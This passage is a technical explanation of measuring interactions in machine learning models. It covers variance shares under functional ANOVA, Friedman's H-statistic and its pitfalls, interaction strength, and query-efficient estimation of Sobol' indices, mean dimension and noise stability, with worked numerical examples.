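The share is 0 at m = 0, 40% at m = 0.5 and 78% at m = 0.8, although the model is the same product in each case. When x2 is nearly always +1, the product nearly always equals x1, so a curve for x1 describes it well. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general rule that, in a two-input model with independent inputs, a product term adds to the main effect of each input in proportion to the mean of the other.

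The choice of distribution also affects explanations of real models. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They separated the main effects from the interactions under several reference distributions, including a uniform one and one based on the training data. The models' predictions stayed the same, but the strength of the main effects varied considerably. They conclude that interpreting an effect requires specifying the distribution. An auditor who reports a main-effect share should therefore also report the population, since the same model may have a much lower share in a different one.

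The product with m = 0.8 also shows why squaring the error matters. The best additive summary under squared error is 0.8x1 + 0.8x2 − 0.64, which the table compares with a simpler one, x1 + x2 − 1.

| x1 | x2 | Probability | Output f | 0.8x1 + 0.8x2 − 0.64 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 81% | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 9% | −1 | −0.64 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 9% | −1 | −0.64 | −1 |
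| −1 | −1 | 1% | 1 | −2.24 | −3 |

The simpler summary is exactly right in 99% of cases, while the other is never exactly right. The simpler one also has a smaller average absolute error, 0.04 compared with about 0.13. Yet its R² is lower, at 0.73 against 0.78, because squaring gives heavy weight to the 1% of cases where it is wrong by 4. A ceiling of 78% therefore does not mean that an additive summary must be wrong in 22% of cases.

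### How the output scale changes the share

A model can output a probability directly or as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose the log-odds are 4x1 + 4x2 − 4 and each input is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise. On the log-odds scale, the model is additive, so its main-effect share is 100%.

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds | Probability |
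|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| +1 | −1 | −4 | 0.018 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | 0.018 |
| −1 | −1 | −12 | 0.000006 |

On the probability scale, raising x1 adds 0.964 when x2 is +1 and only 0.018 when x2 is −1. The two main effects have a combined variance of about 0.121 and the interaction about 0.056, so the main-effect share is about 68%. The interaction comes from the constant of −4. Without it, the four probabilities would be almost 1, 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0. Raising x1 would then add the same amount at either value of x2, so the share would be 100% on both scales.

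With the constant, the probabilities are close to those of a logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise. Lengerich and colleagues show that for balanced inputs, AND and OR have the same interaction with opposite signs, and that each consists of main effects plus a multiple of exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one input is +1. The main-effect share is two thirds for AND and OR and zero for exclusive OR.

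Lengerich and colleagues give another example of the effect of scale. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the product x1x2 has an interaction, and its main-effect share is 6/7, or about 86%. The logarithm of the product is log x1 + log x2, which has no interaction. The logarithm is an increasing function, so cases ranked by f have the same order on both scales.

Some interactions do not depend on the scale in this way. The product of two balanced inputs takes only the values +1 and −1, and so does exclusive OR if we relabel its outputs. Any rescaling of a two-valued output only changes the two values and leaves every variance share the same, so the main-effect share stays at zero.

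For a classifier, the analyst has to choose a scale before computing the share. Researchers have measured one digit classifier both before and after the softmax, the step that turns its scores into probabilities. The share may be low for probabilities but not for log-odds. In the example above, adding the two curves on the log-odds scale and converting the total to a probability reproduces the model exactly. The 68% limit applies only to summaries that add up contributions to the probability itself.

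## Friedman's H-statistic and what it adds to the variance shares

A low main-effect share shows that single curves cannot describe a model well, but it does not show which inputs are responsible. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed a family of measures, known as Friedman's H-statistic, that can locate the interactions. Each measure compares a partial dependence function with what it would be if a particular interaction were absent. Friedman and Popescu did not use functional ANOVA to build the measures, but when the inputs are independent, every H-statistic is a ratio of component variances, so an analyst who knows the components can calculate it by hand.

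### The formulas

Let PD_j be the partial dependence of f on x_j, PD_jk its partial dependence on the pair x_j and x_k, and PD_−j its partial dependence on every input except x_j. In the formulas, each of these functions, and f itself, is taken to have an average of zero, and E is the average over the cases in the data.

If x_j and x_k do not interact, PD_jk is simply PD_j + PD_k. The pairwise statistic measures the departure from this sum:

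H²_jk = E[(PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)²] / E[PD_jk²]

The numerator is the variance of what remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting the two single-variable curves. The denominator is the variance of that joint effect, not of the whole model. With independent inputs, the numerator is the variance of the component f_jk, and the denominator is that variance plus the variances of the two main effects.

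If x_j interacts with no other input, f is the sum of PD_j and PD_−j. The one-against-all statistic is therefore

H²_j = E[(f − PD_j − PD_−j)²] / E[f²]

The numerator of Friedman's H_j² for a single input x_j contains every interaction that involves x_j, whatever the order, and the denominator is the variance of f. With independent inputs, H_j² equals the total Sobol' index of x_j minus its first-order index.

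The three-way statistic isolates what a triple adds to its pairs:

H²_jkl = E[(PD_jkl − PD_jk − PD_jl − PD_kl + PD_j + PD_k + PD_l)²] / E[PD_jkl²]

The signs alternate as in the inclusion-exclusion formula. The denominator is the variance of the joint effect of the three inputs.

Later authors added a total version for the whole model. *h2*, a documentation page for the R package hstats, gives it as

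H² = E[(f − PD_1 − … − PD_d)²] / E[f²]

The total H² is one minus the fidelity of the additive summary built from partial dependence curves. When the inputs are independent, no additive summary has higher fidelity, so the total H² is one minus the main effects' share of the variance.

For the three-input example, f = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 + 2x1x2x3 with balanced inputs, the component variances are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which give the following values.

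| Statistic | Numerator | Denominator | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair x1, x2 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Pair x1, x3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pair x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 against all | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| x2 against all | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| x3 against all | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Triple x1, x2, x3 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The one-against-all values add up to 1.4, far more than the total of 0.5, because each interaction counts once for every input in it. If the inputs are independent, these values still bound the total. It is at least as large as the largest of them, and it is at most half their sum because every interaction involves at least two inputs. Here the total must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so the main-effect share is between 30% and 50%.

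Some papers and programs report H², and others report its square root, H. The difference matters for small values, because an H of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the variance in the denominator.

### Why small pairwise values do not license an additive summary

An additive summary of the example has a fidelity of at most 0.5, although the pairwise values alone might suggest a better fit, since two are zero and the third is 1/6. The three-way interaction carries 40% of the variance but does not appear in any pairwise value, because computing PD_jk averages over the third input, which removes the three-way term. The gap is much wider for f = x1 + x2 + x3 + 10x1x2x3, where every pairwise value is zero and the main-effect share is 3/103, or about 3%.

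Friedman and Popescu's search starts with the one-against-all values. They then look for the partners of each input that stands out, and test triples if an input has more than one partner. On the three-input example, this search would stop before testing the triple, since x1 and x2 have only each other as partners and x3 has none. But x3's one-against-all value of 0.4 shows that it interacts with something, and since it has no partner in any pair, it must belong to an interaction of higher order.

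It is easy to draw the stronger conclusion from pairwise values. For example, in *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning*, Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider (2026) trained a very small neural network to predict the daily change in albedo, the fraction of sunlight that snow reflects, from four inputs: the current albedo, air temperature, snowfall and the height of the sun. The six pairwise H values range from 0.04 to 0.18. From these, they infer that interactions account for less than 5% of the variance of the predictions and that the model is mainly additive.

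The largest value squared is about 0.03, but that is a fraction of one pair's joint effect. If the inputs were independent, the sum of the six squares would cap the combined share of all pairwise interactions at about 9%. It would not cap the share of the four possible three-way interactions or the four-way interaction. The network may well be close to additive anyway. It receives the product of albedo and temperature directly, yet that pair has the lowest of the six values. This is probably because albedo stays between 0.3 and 1 in this model, and a product with a factor far from zero consists largely of main effects. The total H² would test directly whether the network is close to additive, and it requires only four curves.

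### One number for the whole model

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes a similar total, interaction strength (IAS), which uses accumulated local effects instead of partial dependence. To draw an input's accumulated local effects curve, the analyst divides the input's range into short intervals, averages the change in f when the cases in each interval move from one end to the other, and adds up these averages along the range. The IAS is the mean squared difference between f and the sum of these curves, divided by the variance of f. With independent inputs, each curve is a main effect, so the IAS equals the total H² and is 0.5 in the three-input example.

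Both totals measure how much of the model's variance one particular additive summary misses, and the best additive summary fits at least as well. A low total therefore shows that a good additive summary exists even if the inputs are dependent, but a high total rules one out only if the inputs are independent. In an example from ModelOriented, which publishes hstats, a boosted-tree model of about 14,000 house sales in Miami has a total H² of 0.10. Together, the partial dependence curves of its six inputs capture 90% of the variance in the predicted log prices, although they cannot show that age matters less for houses near the ocean.

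Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl measured the IAS of several kinds of model on four datasets. The table gives their results for the two most flexible kinds.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Boston housing | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Abalone | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Superconductivity | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the abalone data, where the models predict the age of shellfish, both had a mean squared error of 4.6, but the forest had more than twice the interaction strength. Interaction strength is a property of the fitted model, and two models that predict equally well can differ greatly in how accurately single-feature curves describe them.

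Sometimes a model that single-feature curves can describe well is considerably less accurate than one with strong interactions. In a search over many models that predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 and an IAS of 0.64, so its accumulated local effects curves captured only 36% of its variance. The best model with an IAS of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52, and a support vector machine with no measurable interactions had an error of 0.58.

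Neither total separates pairwise interactions from three-way ones, which Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl list as a limitation. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a high value whether adding pairwise effects to the summary would help.

### When the denominator is tiny

The pairwise statistic can also make interactions look too strong. Suppose f = 10x1 + 0.1x2x3 with the same balanced inputs. The joint effect of x2 and x3 is 0.1x2x3, and their single curves are flat, so the interaction is the whole joint effect and H² is 1. But the interaction accounts for only 0.01 of the total variance of 100.01, or about 0.01%, so an additive summary would be almost perfect.

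The same property distorts rankings of interactions. In f = 10x1 + 10x2 + 3x1x2 + x3x4, the interaction of x1 and x2 has nine times the variance of the interaction of x3 and x4, but its H² is only 9/209, or about 0.04, while the H² of x3 and x4 is 1. *REPID* (2022) proves that, in general, the denominator depends on the main effects of the two inputs, so the pair with the highest H need not have the strongest interaction.

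This happens with fitted models too. A standard test problem, also due to Friedman, has five inputs that affect the outcome and five that do not, and its only interaction is between x1 and x2. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy fitted a boosted-tree model to data from this problem in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). The H-statistic was highest for the pairs (x8, x9) and (x7, x10), which contain only irrelevant inputs, and did not detect the true interaction. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley found something similar with a random forest in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021). The irrelevant inputs had almost no joint effect, so dividing by its variance inflated the small interactions the forest had picked up from noise.

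Friedman and Popescu anticipated this problem in the original paper and suggested replacing the denominator with the variance of f. The value for x2 and x3 in the first example then falls from 1 to 0.0001. When the inputs are independent, the modified statistic is the component's share of the variance. In the three-input example, the value for x1 and x2 changes from 1/6 to 0.1 and the value for the triple stays at 0.4, so the two now add up to the total H² of 0.5. Inglis and colleagues prefer to drop the denominator and take the square root of the numerator, which measures interaction strength in the units of the model's output. When they did this, most of the false interactions disappeared.

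Friedman and Popescu recommend the original version for finding every interaction, including those with little influence on the predictions. The version with the total variance is better for judging a global summary, because influence on the predictions is what matters there.

### How large a value could arise by chance?

A model fitted to noisy data usually contains some interactions even if the process that generated the data has none. Friedman and Popescu therefore use a parametric bootstrap to compare each H-statistic with the values it takes when that process has no interactions.

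To check whether noise could explain a high H-statistic, Friedman and Popescu first fit an additive model to the original data. They then create an artificial dataset with the same inputs, in which each case's outcome is the additive model's prediction plus the prediction error of another case, chosen by a random shuffle. For a classifier, they instead draw each outcome at random, with a probability that the additive model determines. The true relationship in the artificial data therefore has no interactions. They train a full model on this dataset with exactly the procedure that produced the original model, compute the H-statistics, and repeat the process with new shuffles or draws. If the original value is well above the artificial ones, noise is unlikely to explain it.

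*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) applies the method to a model that predicts depression scores from the personality tests of 112 people. The model is a weighted sum of simple rules, and the most important rule combines a self-consciousness score with a score for openness to new actions. A comparison with 100 artificial datasets gave no evidence that either score interacts with any other input. A rule that uses two inputs may reflect two main effects, or other rules may cancel the interaction.

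The bootstrap only tests whether an interaction is likely to exist in the process that generated the data. A faithful summary must also reproduce the model's errors, so an H value within the range expected by chance doesn't justify leaving the interaction out of the summary.

The test also requires a way of fitting a comparable additive model and retraining the model many times, which someone who can only query a black box cannot do. The chapter *Feature Interaction* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning therefore describes the test as specific to certain kinds of model. It adds that nobody has settled how large H must be for an interaction to count as strong. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, raises the same difficulty and recommends looking at the two-input partial dependence plot before believing a high value.

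### The experiments of 2008

Friedman and Popescu first tried the statistics on simulated data, where they could check the answers. They generated 5,000 cases with 100 inputs, of which only eight affected the outcome. The true function contained a product of three factors in x1, x2 and x3, an exponential of the difference between x4 and x5, and separate curves for x6, x7 and x8. They added noise with half the standard deviation of the true function.

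They fitted a rule ensemble, the kind of model that Fokkema used, and obtained comparison values from ten bootstrap runs. The one-against-all statistics were high relative to these values for x1, x2 and x3, and less so for x4 and x5. The pairwise and three-way statistics then indicated a three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3 and a two-way interaction between x4 and x5, as in the true function. There was no evidence of any other interaction.

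They also compared the full model with one restricted to main effects, using the average absolute error divided by the error of always predicting the median. Against the true function, the error was 0.18 for the full model and 0.43 for the main-effects model. Against the noisy outcomes, the errors were 0.49 and 0.61. The noise raises both models' errors and makes the interactions look less important than they are.

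These errors are high given that main effects account for about 82% of the function's variance, according to Friedman and Popescu's formula. Pairwise interactions account for another 16% and the three-way interaction for only 2%. Most of the variance of the three-factor product belongs to main effects because all its factors are positive. The best possible additive function would still miss the true one by about 0.43 standard deviations. The two error scales are not identical, but the main-effects model was probably close to the best that any additive model could do. So even with a main-effect share of 82%, the full model could cut the error by more than half.

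The second experiment used the Boston housing data, which give 13 inputs and the median house value for each of 506 neighbourhoods. The full model had an error of 0.33, the main-effects model 0.37 and a linear model 0.49. Using the statistics, Friedman and Popescu found evidence that house size interacts with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, and that the proportion of lower-status residents interacts with pollution and with distance to employment centres. They found no three-way interactions involving house size or the proportion of lower-status residents.

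The small drop in error from 0.37 to 0.33 may considerably understate the role of interactions. The simulation shows that this can happen when error is measured against noisy outcomes, which are all that real data provide. The comparison also measures accuracy, not fidelity, because the additive model was trained on house values instead of the full model's outputs.

### A test without retraining

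Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, developed a test that needs only the outputs of a trained model. They argue that the bootstrap is slow, that earlier simulations found too many false positives with H², and that nobody had systematically studied how often tests based on H² detect real interactions.

Their test for whether x1 takes part in any interaction compares two variances. The analyst builds the function g = PD_1 + PD_−1, which equals f if x1 takes part in no interaction, and subtracts the variance of g from the variance of f. In the three-input example, g is 2x1 + x2, with a variance of 5, so the difference is 10 − 5 = 5. The difference equals the numerator of the one-against-all statistic, as it always does when the inputs are independent.

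The difference must then be tested against zero, and an identity makes this easy:

Var(f) − Var(g) = Cov(f + g, f − g)

A covariance is the average of one product per case, so an ordinary z-test, which divides an average by its standard error, can show whether the difference is larger than sampling error would explain. The analyst can also test several inputs together by giving each its own curve in g.

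Welchowski and Edelmann ran about a million tests on linear models with five inputs and between 100 and 300 cases. When a correctly specified model had no interactions with the tested inputs, the test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended. With little or no correlation between the inputs, it detected real interactions about 80% of the time with no more than 200 cases. Stronger correlation and additional inputs both reduced the detection rate. In simulations with 1,000 cases, a single interaction and low correlation, about a quarter of the test values fell below zero once there were around 30 inputs.

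A variant of the test uses the actual outcomes to measure whether the interactions make the model more accurate. Neither version replaces the variance shares, because a significant result alone does not show how much an additive summary would miss. With enough cases, a test can detect an interaction as small as the one in 10x1 + 0.1x2x3.

### Cost and values above 1

The H-statistic requires many model queries because each value of a partial dependence function is an average over the data. According to *Feature Interaction*, n cases can require up to 2n² queries for one pair of inputs and 3n² for one input against all the others. That is up to 500,000 and 750,000 queries with 500 cases, and up to 200 million for a single pair with 10,000 cases. A model with 100 inputs also has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which is too many to test in practice. The hstats package uses 500 cases by default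 and computes pairwise values only for the inputs with the strongest overall interactions. The Miami example took two seconds on a laptop. Using fewer cases makes the values less stable, so the textbook chapter recommends repeating the calculation to see how much they vary.

H² sometimes exceeds 1, even though it is meant to be a fraction of variance. With independent inputs, the exact value cannot exceed 1 because the numerator is one of the variances that add up to the denominator. When inputs are correlated, an interaction can partly cancel the main effects over the cases that actually occur, leaving the joint effect with less variance than the interaction itself. A total H² above 1 means that the sum of the partial dependence curves has a negative R², so predicting the model's average output for every case would be more accurate.

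## Estimating the shares from a limited number of queries

A model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 variance components. The digit images that Hoyt and Owen studied have 784 pixels, which gives more than 10^236 components, too many to estimate one by one. But the main-effect share depends on only two totals, the summed variance of the main effects and the variance of f. An analyst can estimate these by comparing outputs at points that share some inputs, by measuring how quickly outputs diverge as more inputs change, or by fitting an additive model. All three methods assume independent inputs.

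### Comparing outputs at points that share inputs

Draw two points x and z independently from the reference distribution. To isolate the main effect of input j, build a hybrid point y_j that takes input j from x and every other input from z. The points x and y_j then have only input j in common. At any given value of that input, their outputs are independent and both average E[f | x_j], so their covariance comes entirely from the main effect:

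Var(f_j) = E[f(x) × f(y_j)] − E[f]²

Dividing by Var(f) gives the first-order Sobol' index. For the total index, the analyst keeps x and replaces only input j with its value from z. Calling the new point w_j,

total variance involving x_j = ½ E[(f(x) − f(w_j))²]

Half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance. Here the draws differ only in input j, so components that do not contain x_j cancel in the subtraction.

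In the three-input example, f = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 + 2x1x2x3 with balanced inputs, redrawing x3 leaves its value unchanged half the time and otherwise changes the output by 4. Half the squared difference in output is therefore 0 or 8 with equal probability. Its average is 4, which is 40% of the total variance of 10, as before.

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) describes the standard design, which estimates all the first-order and total indices from N(d + 2) queries, where N is the number of repetitions and d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 1,000 repetitions, that is 22,000 queries.

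Total indices are usually easier to estimate than first-order indices. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimated total index of x3 has a standard error of about 0.013. The estimate of its first-order index, whose true value is zero, has a standard error of about 0.034 and is negative about half the time. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) proves that no sum of squared output differences gives an unbiased estimate of a main effect's variance, so negative estimates can't be ruled out as simply as they can for total indices. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares several estimators on equal budgets of 5,000 to a million queries and recommends the simple product formula for indices above 0.4. For indices below 0.1, the product formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a version that takes differences of outputs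 before multiplying them is more accurate. That version uses four queries per repetition.

Another way to estimate a main effect's variance is to fix x_j at many random values, average f over n fresh draws of the other inputs at each value, and take the variance of these averages. Zhang and Chen show that this overestimates the main effect's variance by (Var(f) − Var(f_j))/n, because the averages are noisy. The excess is small for one input but adds up over many. With 100 inputs and n = 100, a model with no main effects would appear to have a main-effect share of 100%.

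Noise also accumulates when an analyst estimates the indices from an existing sample, without choosing the inputs. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, sort the sample into bins by the value of one input and measure how much the output varies within each bin. The same N queries can be reused for every input. But in their example with 1,000 queries and 1,000 inputs, 990 of which have almost no effect, the estimated first-order indices add up to far more than 1. They therefore discard indices that they cannot distinguish from zero. Adding up the remaining indices may understate the main-effect share if many small effects are real.

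When an analyst can choose the inputs, it is better to estimate the sum directly. Owen shows that d + 2 queries per repetition are enough for an unbiased estimate. In the notation above,

Σ Var(f_j) = E[f(x) × (f(y_1) + … + f(y_d) − d × f(z))]

The point z shares no coordinates with x, so subtracting its output d times removes the squared mean that each product contains. Subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every output beforehand reduces the noise without changing the answer. Estimating the total variance of all pairwise interactions takes 2d + 2 queries per repetition. For 100 inputs, 202 queries per repetition cover all 4,950 pairs, so it can be feasible to estimate the ceiling for summaries with pairs even when estimating each pair individually is not.

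### Arranging the queries for the mean dimension

The mean dimension is the sum of the d total indices, so estimating it requires only pairs of points that differ in one input. Hoyt and Owen compare three ways to generate these pairs.

- The naive design draws a new pair of points for every input in every repetition and never reuses an output.
- The radial design starts each repetition from one baseline point and changes each input in turn, always returning to the baseline.
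- Winding stairs changes one input, then changes the next input of the resulting point, and so on, cycling through the inputs. Each output serves in two comparisons.

| Design | Queries | With d = 20 and N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2Nd | 40,000 |
| Radial | N(d + 1) | 21,000 |
| Winding stairs | Nd + 1 | 20,001 |

Reusing outputs can make estimation less efficient. An unusual output at a radial baseline affects all d comparisons in the same direction, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. This does not matter for an additive function, because the baseline's other inputs cancel in every comparison, and the radial design matches the naive design's accuracy with about half the queries. But for a product of d independent standard normal inputs, the radial design has only about 3/d of the naive design's efficiency, or a tenth with 30 inputs, even after accounting for its fewer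 queries.

Winding stairs uses each output in fewer comparisons. Hoyt and Owen recommend restarting it from a new random point after every d changes, which raises the number of queries to N(d + 1). On their digit classifier, this version always had a lower variance than the radial design. The restarts also make the repetitions independent, so error bars are easier to calculate.

All three designs average squared differences, as does one of the most accurate estimators in the benchmark *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020). Puy and colleagues randomly varied the test function, the number of inputs and the sample size so that the ranking of estimators would not depend on one choice of test problem.

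An analyst who has a dataset but no formula for the reference distribution can copy values between records. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, pick two records at random, copy one input's value from the second into the first, and measure how the output changes. This estimates the total index if the inputs are independent. Correlated inputs make the result harder to interpret.

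### What the mean dimension guarantees

Let p_k be the share of variance in components of order k, and let v be the mean dimension. The shares add up to 1, and v = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + …. Every component that is not a main effect has an order of at least 2, so

v ≥ p_1 + 2(1 − p_1) = 2 − p_1

Rearranging gives the guarantee mentioned earlier, p_1 ≥ 2 − v.

A similar argument limits the higher orders. Subtracting the sum of the shares from v leaves v − 1 = p_2 + 2p_3 + 3p_4 + …. Each component of order k or more counts at least k − 1 times in this sum, so

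share of variance at order k or more ≤ (v − 1)/(k − 1)

For the three-input example, v is 1.9. The first inequality guarantees only that the main-effect share is at least 10%, although the true share is 50%. The second limits the three-way interaction's share to 45%, close to the true 40%.

The lower bound on the main-effect share equals the true share when all interactions are pairwise. The Ishigami function, a standard test case, is sin(x1) + 7 sin²(x2) + 0.1x3⁴ sin(x1), with each input uniform between −π and π. Its only interaction is between x1 and x3. Hahn and colleagues give its mean dimension as 1.24, which guarantees a main-effect share of at least 0.76. Zhang and Chen give first-order indices of 0.31 for x1, 0.44 for x2 and zero for x3. Before rounding, these sum to 0.76, which matches the bound.

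A high mean dimension does not rule out a good additive summary. A function of 784 inputs with 99% of its variance in main effects and 1% in the interaction of all 784 has a mean dimension of 8.83. The mean squared order, w = p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3 + …, can help in the other direction. Owen shows that estimating it also takes d + 1 queries per repetition. The expression (k − 2)(k − 3) is 2 for k = 1 and never negative for larger whole numbers, so averaging it over the components gives

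p_1 ≤ (w − 5v + 6)/2

In the three-input example, w is 4.5 and the upper limit is exactly 50%. The limit is informative only when little variance lies above order three. For the function with 784 inputs, the limit is far above 100%.

### Redrawing a fraction of the inputs

Noise stability measures how similar two outputs remain when each input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a fresh draw. Writing x' for the altered point, Saunshi and colleagues define it as

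h(ρ) = E[f(x) × f(x')]

Suppose that the analyst has subtracted the mean from f. A component of order k contributes to h only if all k of its inputs keep their values, which happens with probability ρ^k. If even one input changes, the component averages to zero over the new draw. Therefore

h(ρ)/Var(f) = p_1ρ + p_2ρ² + p_3ρ³ + …

The shares of every order are the coefficients of one polynomial in ρ, however many inputs the model has. For the three-input example, the polynomial is 0.5ρ + 0.1ρ² + 0.4ρ³.

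Saunshi and colleagues first use a single value of ρ. They prove that the fraction of E[f²] that the best linear model misses is at most

(1 − h(ρ)/E[f²]) / (1 − ρ²)

As the example f = 10 + x1x2 showed, this fraction can be small just because the mean is large. Subtracting the mean first removes that problem but makes the bound nearly useless. The ratio h(ρ)/Var(f) then never exceeds ρ, so the bound never falls below 1/(1 + ρ), which is at least one half, even for an additive function. Their proof leaves room for a constant that is no longer there. Without that allowance, the same argument gives a tighter limit on the combined share of the interactions:

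1 − p_1 ≤ (ρ − h(ρ)/Var(f)) / (ρ − ρ²)

The table compares the two limits for the three-input example, where the interactions really account for 50% of the variance.

| ρ | h(ρ)/Var(f) | Published limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.823 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 96% | 54% |

As ρ approaches 1, the tighter limit approaches v − 1, the limit from the mean dimension. Smaller values of ρ bring it closer to the true value but also magnify sampling error. An error of 0.01 in h(ρ)/Var(f) shifts the limit by 4 percentage points at ρ = 0.5 and by 11 at ρ = 0.1.

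Saunshi and colleagues get an estimate instead of a bound by measuring h at 0, ρ and 2ρ and fitting a quadratic with nonnegative coefficients. The constant and linear coefficients estimate the squared mean and the main-effect variance. Subtracting both from E[f²] leaves the interaction variance. With exact values of h at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the quadratic for the three-input example gives a main-effect share of 49.2%, which is 0.8 points too low because the quadratic ignores the cubic term.

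A smaller ρ reduces this error but amplifies noise, because the linear coefficient depends on differences in h divided by ρ. Saunshi and colleagues balance the two effects and prove that, for bounded outputs, an error of at most ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ queries, with ρ near √ε. Fitting a linear model with d coefficients can require on the order of d/ε² queries. The first count does not depend on the number of inputs, but halving the error multiplies it by eight.

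The method needs many queries even when there are only a few inputs. To estimate the main-effect share of the three-input example with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the quadratic with ρ = 0.1 would need roughly 680,000 queries, while Owen's direct sum would need about 12,000. Noise stability is more attractive with thousands of inputs. Saunshi and colleagues applied it to 10,000 training images, where each image is an input and each query means training a network. For each of three values of ρ, they used 600 pairs of training sets with ten training runs per set, or 12,000 networks, whereas the earlier work that fitted linear models had trained about a million. The estimates were still somewhat noisy, and those with ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 had a rank correlation of about 0.8 across test images.

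### Fitting an additive model to the outputs

An analyst can also query f at random inputs, fit an additive model to the outputs and compute its R² on fresh inputs. No additive model can have an R² above the main-effect share, so this score is a lower bound on the share, apart from sampling error. The fitted model is also a usable summary of f, which the variance formulas do not provide.

The fresh inputs are essential because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in its training sample. Suppose the true ceiling is 0.5 and the additive model has 900 coefficients fitted to 9,000 queries. The interactions act much like random noise in this fit, so ordinary least squares would typically score about 0.55 on the training queries and 0.45 on new ones.

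The curves may also have the wrong shape. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides each input's range into bins and fits a table of main effects and pairwise interactions to a network's outputs by least squares. It then centres the tables so that each main effect and each row and column of an interaction averages zero, which prevents the same effect from appearing in two places. Table entries are constant within each bin, so the fit loses any variation there. For f = x1 with x1 uniform, four equal bins capture 94% of the variance and ten capture 99%, although the function is additive. Finer bins need more queries because there are more coefficients to fit. With 20 inputs, the main effects and pairwise interactions have 1,770 free coefficients at four bins per input and 15,570 at ten.

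A low score may therefore reflect either strong interactions or a weak fit. The analyst can distinguish them by examining the residual f − g. Subtracting an additive g leaves every interaction unchanged, so any main effects in the residual come from errors in g's curves. If g has the right average, the summed variance of these main effects, divided by Var(f), is exactly the R² that better curves could add. The analyst can estimate this sum by applying Owen's formula to f − g instead of f. In the three-input example, the summary 2x1 has a fidelity of 0.4. The residual still contains the main effect x2, with a variance of 1 out of f's total of 10, so better curves could raise the fidelity to at most 0.5. The remaining shortfall comes from interactions.

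Two less demanding checks are also less conclusive. If R² keeps rising as the analyst adds queries or flexibility, the fit has not reached the ceiling, but a plateau may only mean that the curves cannot take the right shape. The analyst can also refit the additive model to artificial data made by adding g's shuffled residuals to its predictions, as in Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap. If the refitted model recovers g poorly, the sample is too small, but this test cannot detect a shape that g cannot represent.

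When f can't be queried further, Vannucci fits a flexible model to the available data and calculates first-order indices from that model's predictions. The estimates converge to the right values if the fitted model converges to the true function and the inputs are independent. With a finite sample, they describe the fitted model and can differ substantially from the indices of f even when fidelity is high. If the fitted model has a fidelity of 0.99 and its main effects have half of f's variance, the main-effect share of f could be anywhere from 37% to 65%. The range is this wide because an error with 1% of f's variance has 10% of f's standard deviation and could lie entirely in the main effects.

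### Error bars and outputs that hardly vary

For an average over independent repetitions, the standard error is the standard deviation between repetitions divided by √N, so halving it takes four times as many queries. In the radial design, the d comparisons within a repetition are correlated, so this calculation requires the standard deviation of the repetition totals. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives formulas for the large-sample variances of individual indices. A bootstrap that resamples whole repetitions and recalculates the share each time also accounts for the uncertainty in Var(f).

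Uncertainty in the estimated mean dimension v carries over to the lower bound on the main-effect share. If the estimate is 1.10 with an upper confidence limit of 1.13, the analyst can claim a main-effect share of at least 87%, not 90%. It is normal for estimates to fall slightly outside the theoretical limits. In a simulation with a million evaluations, Hoyt and Owen estimated a mean dimension of 0.9983 for a function of one input, although the true value must be 1.

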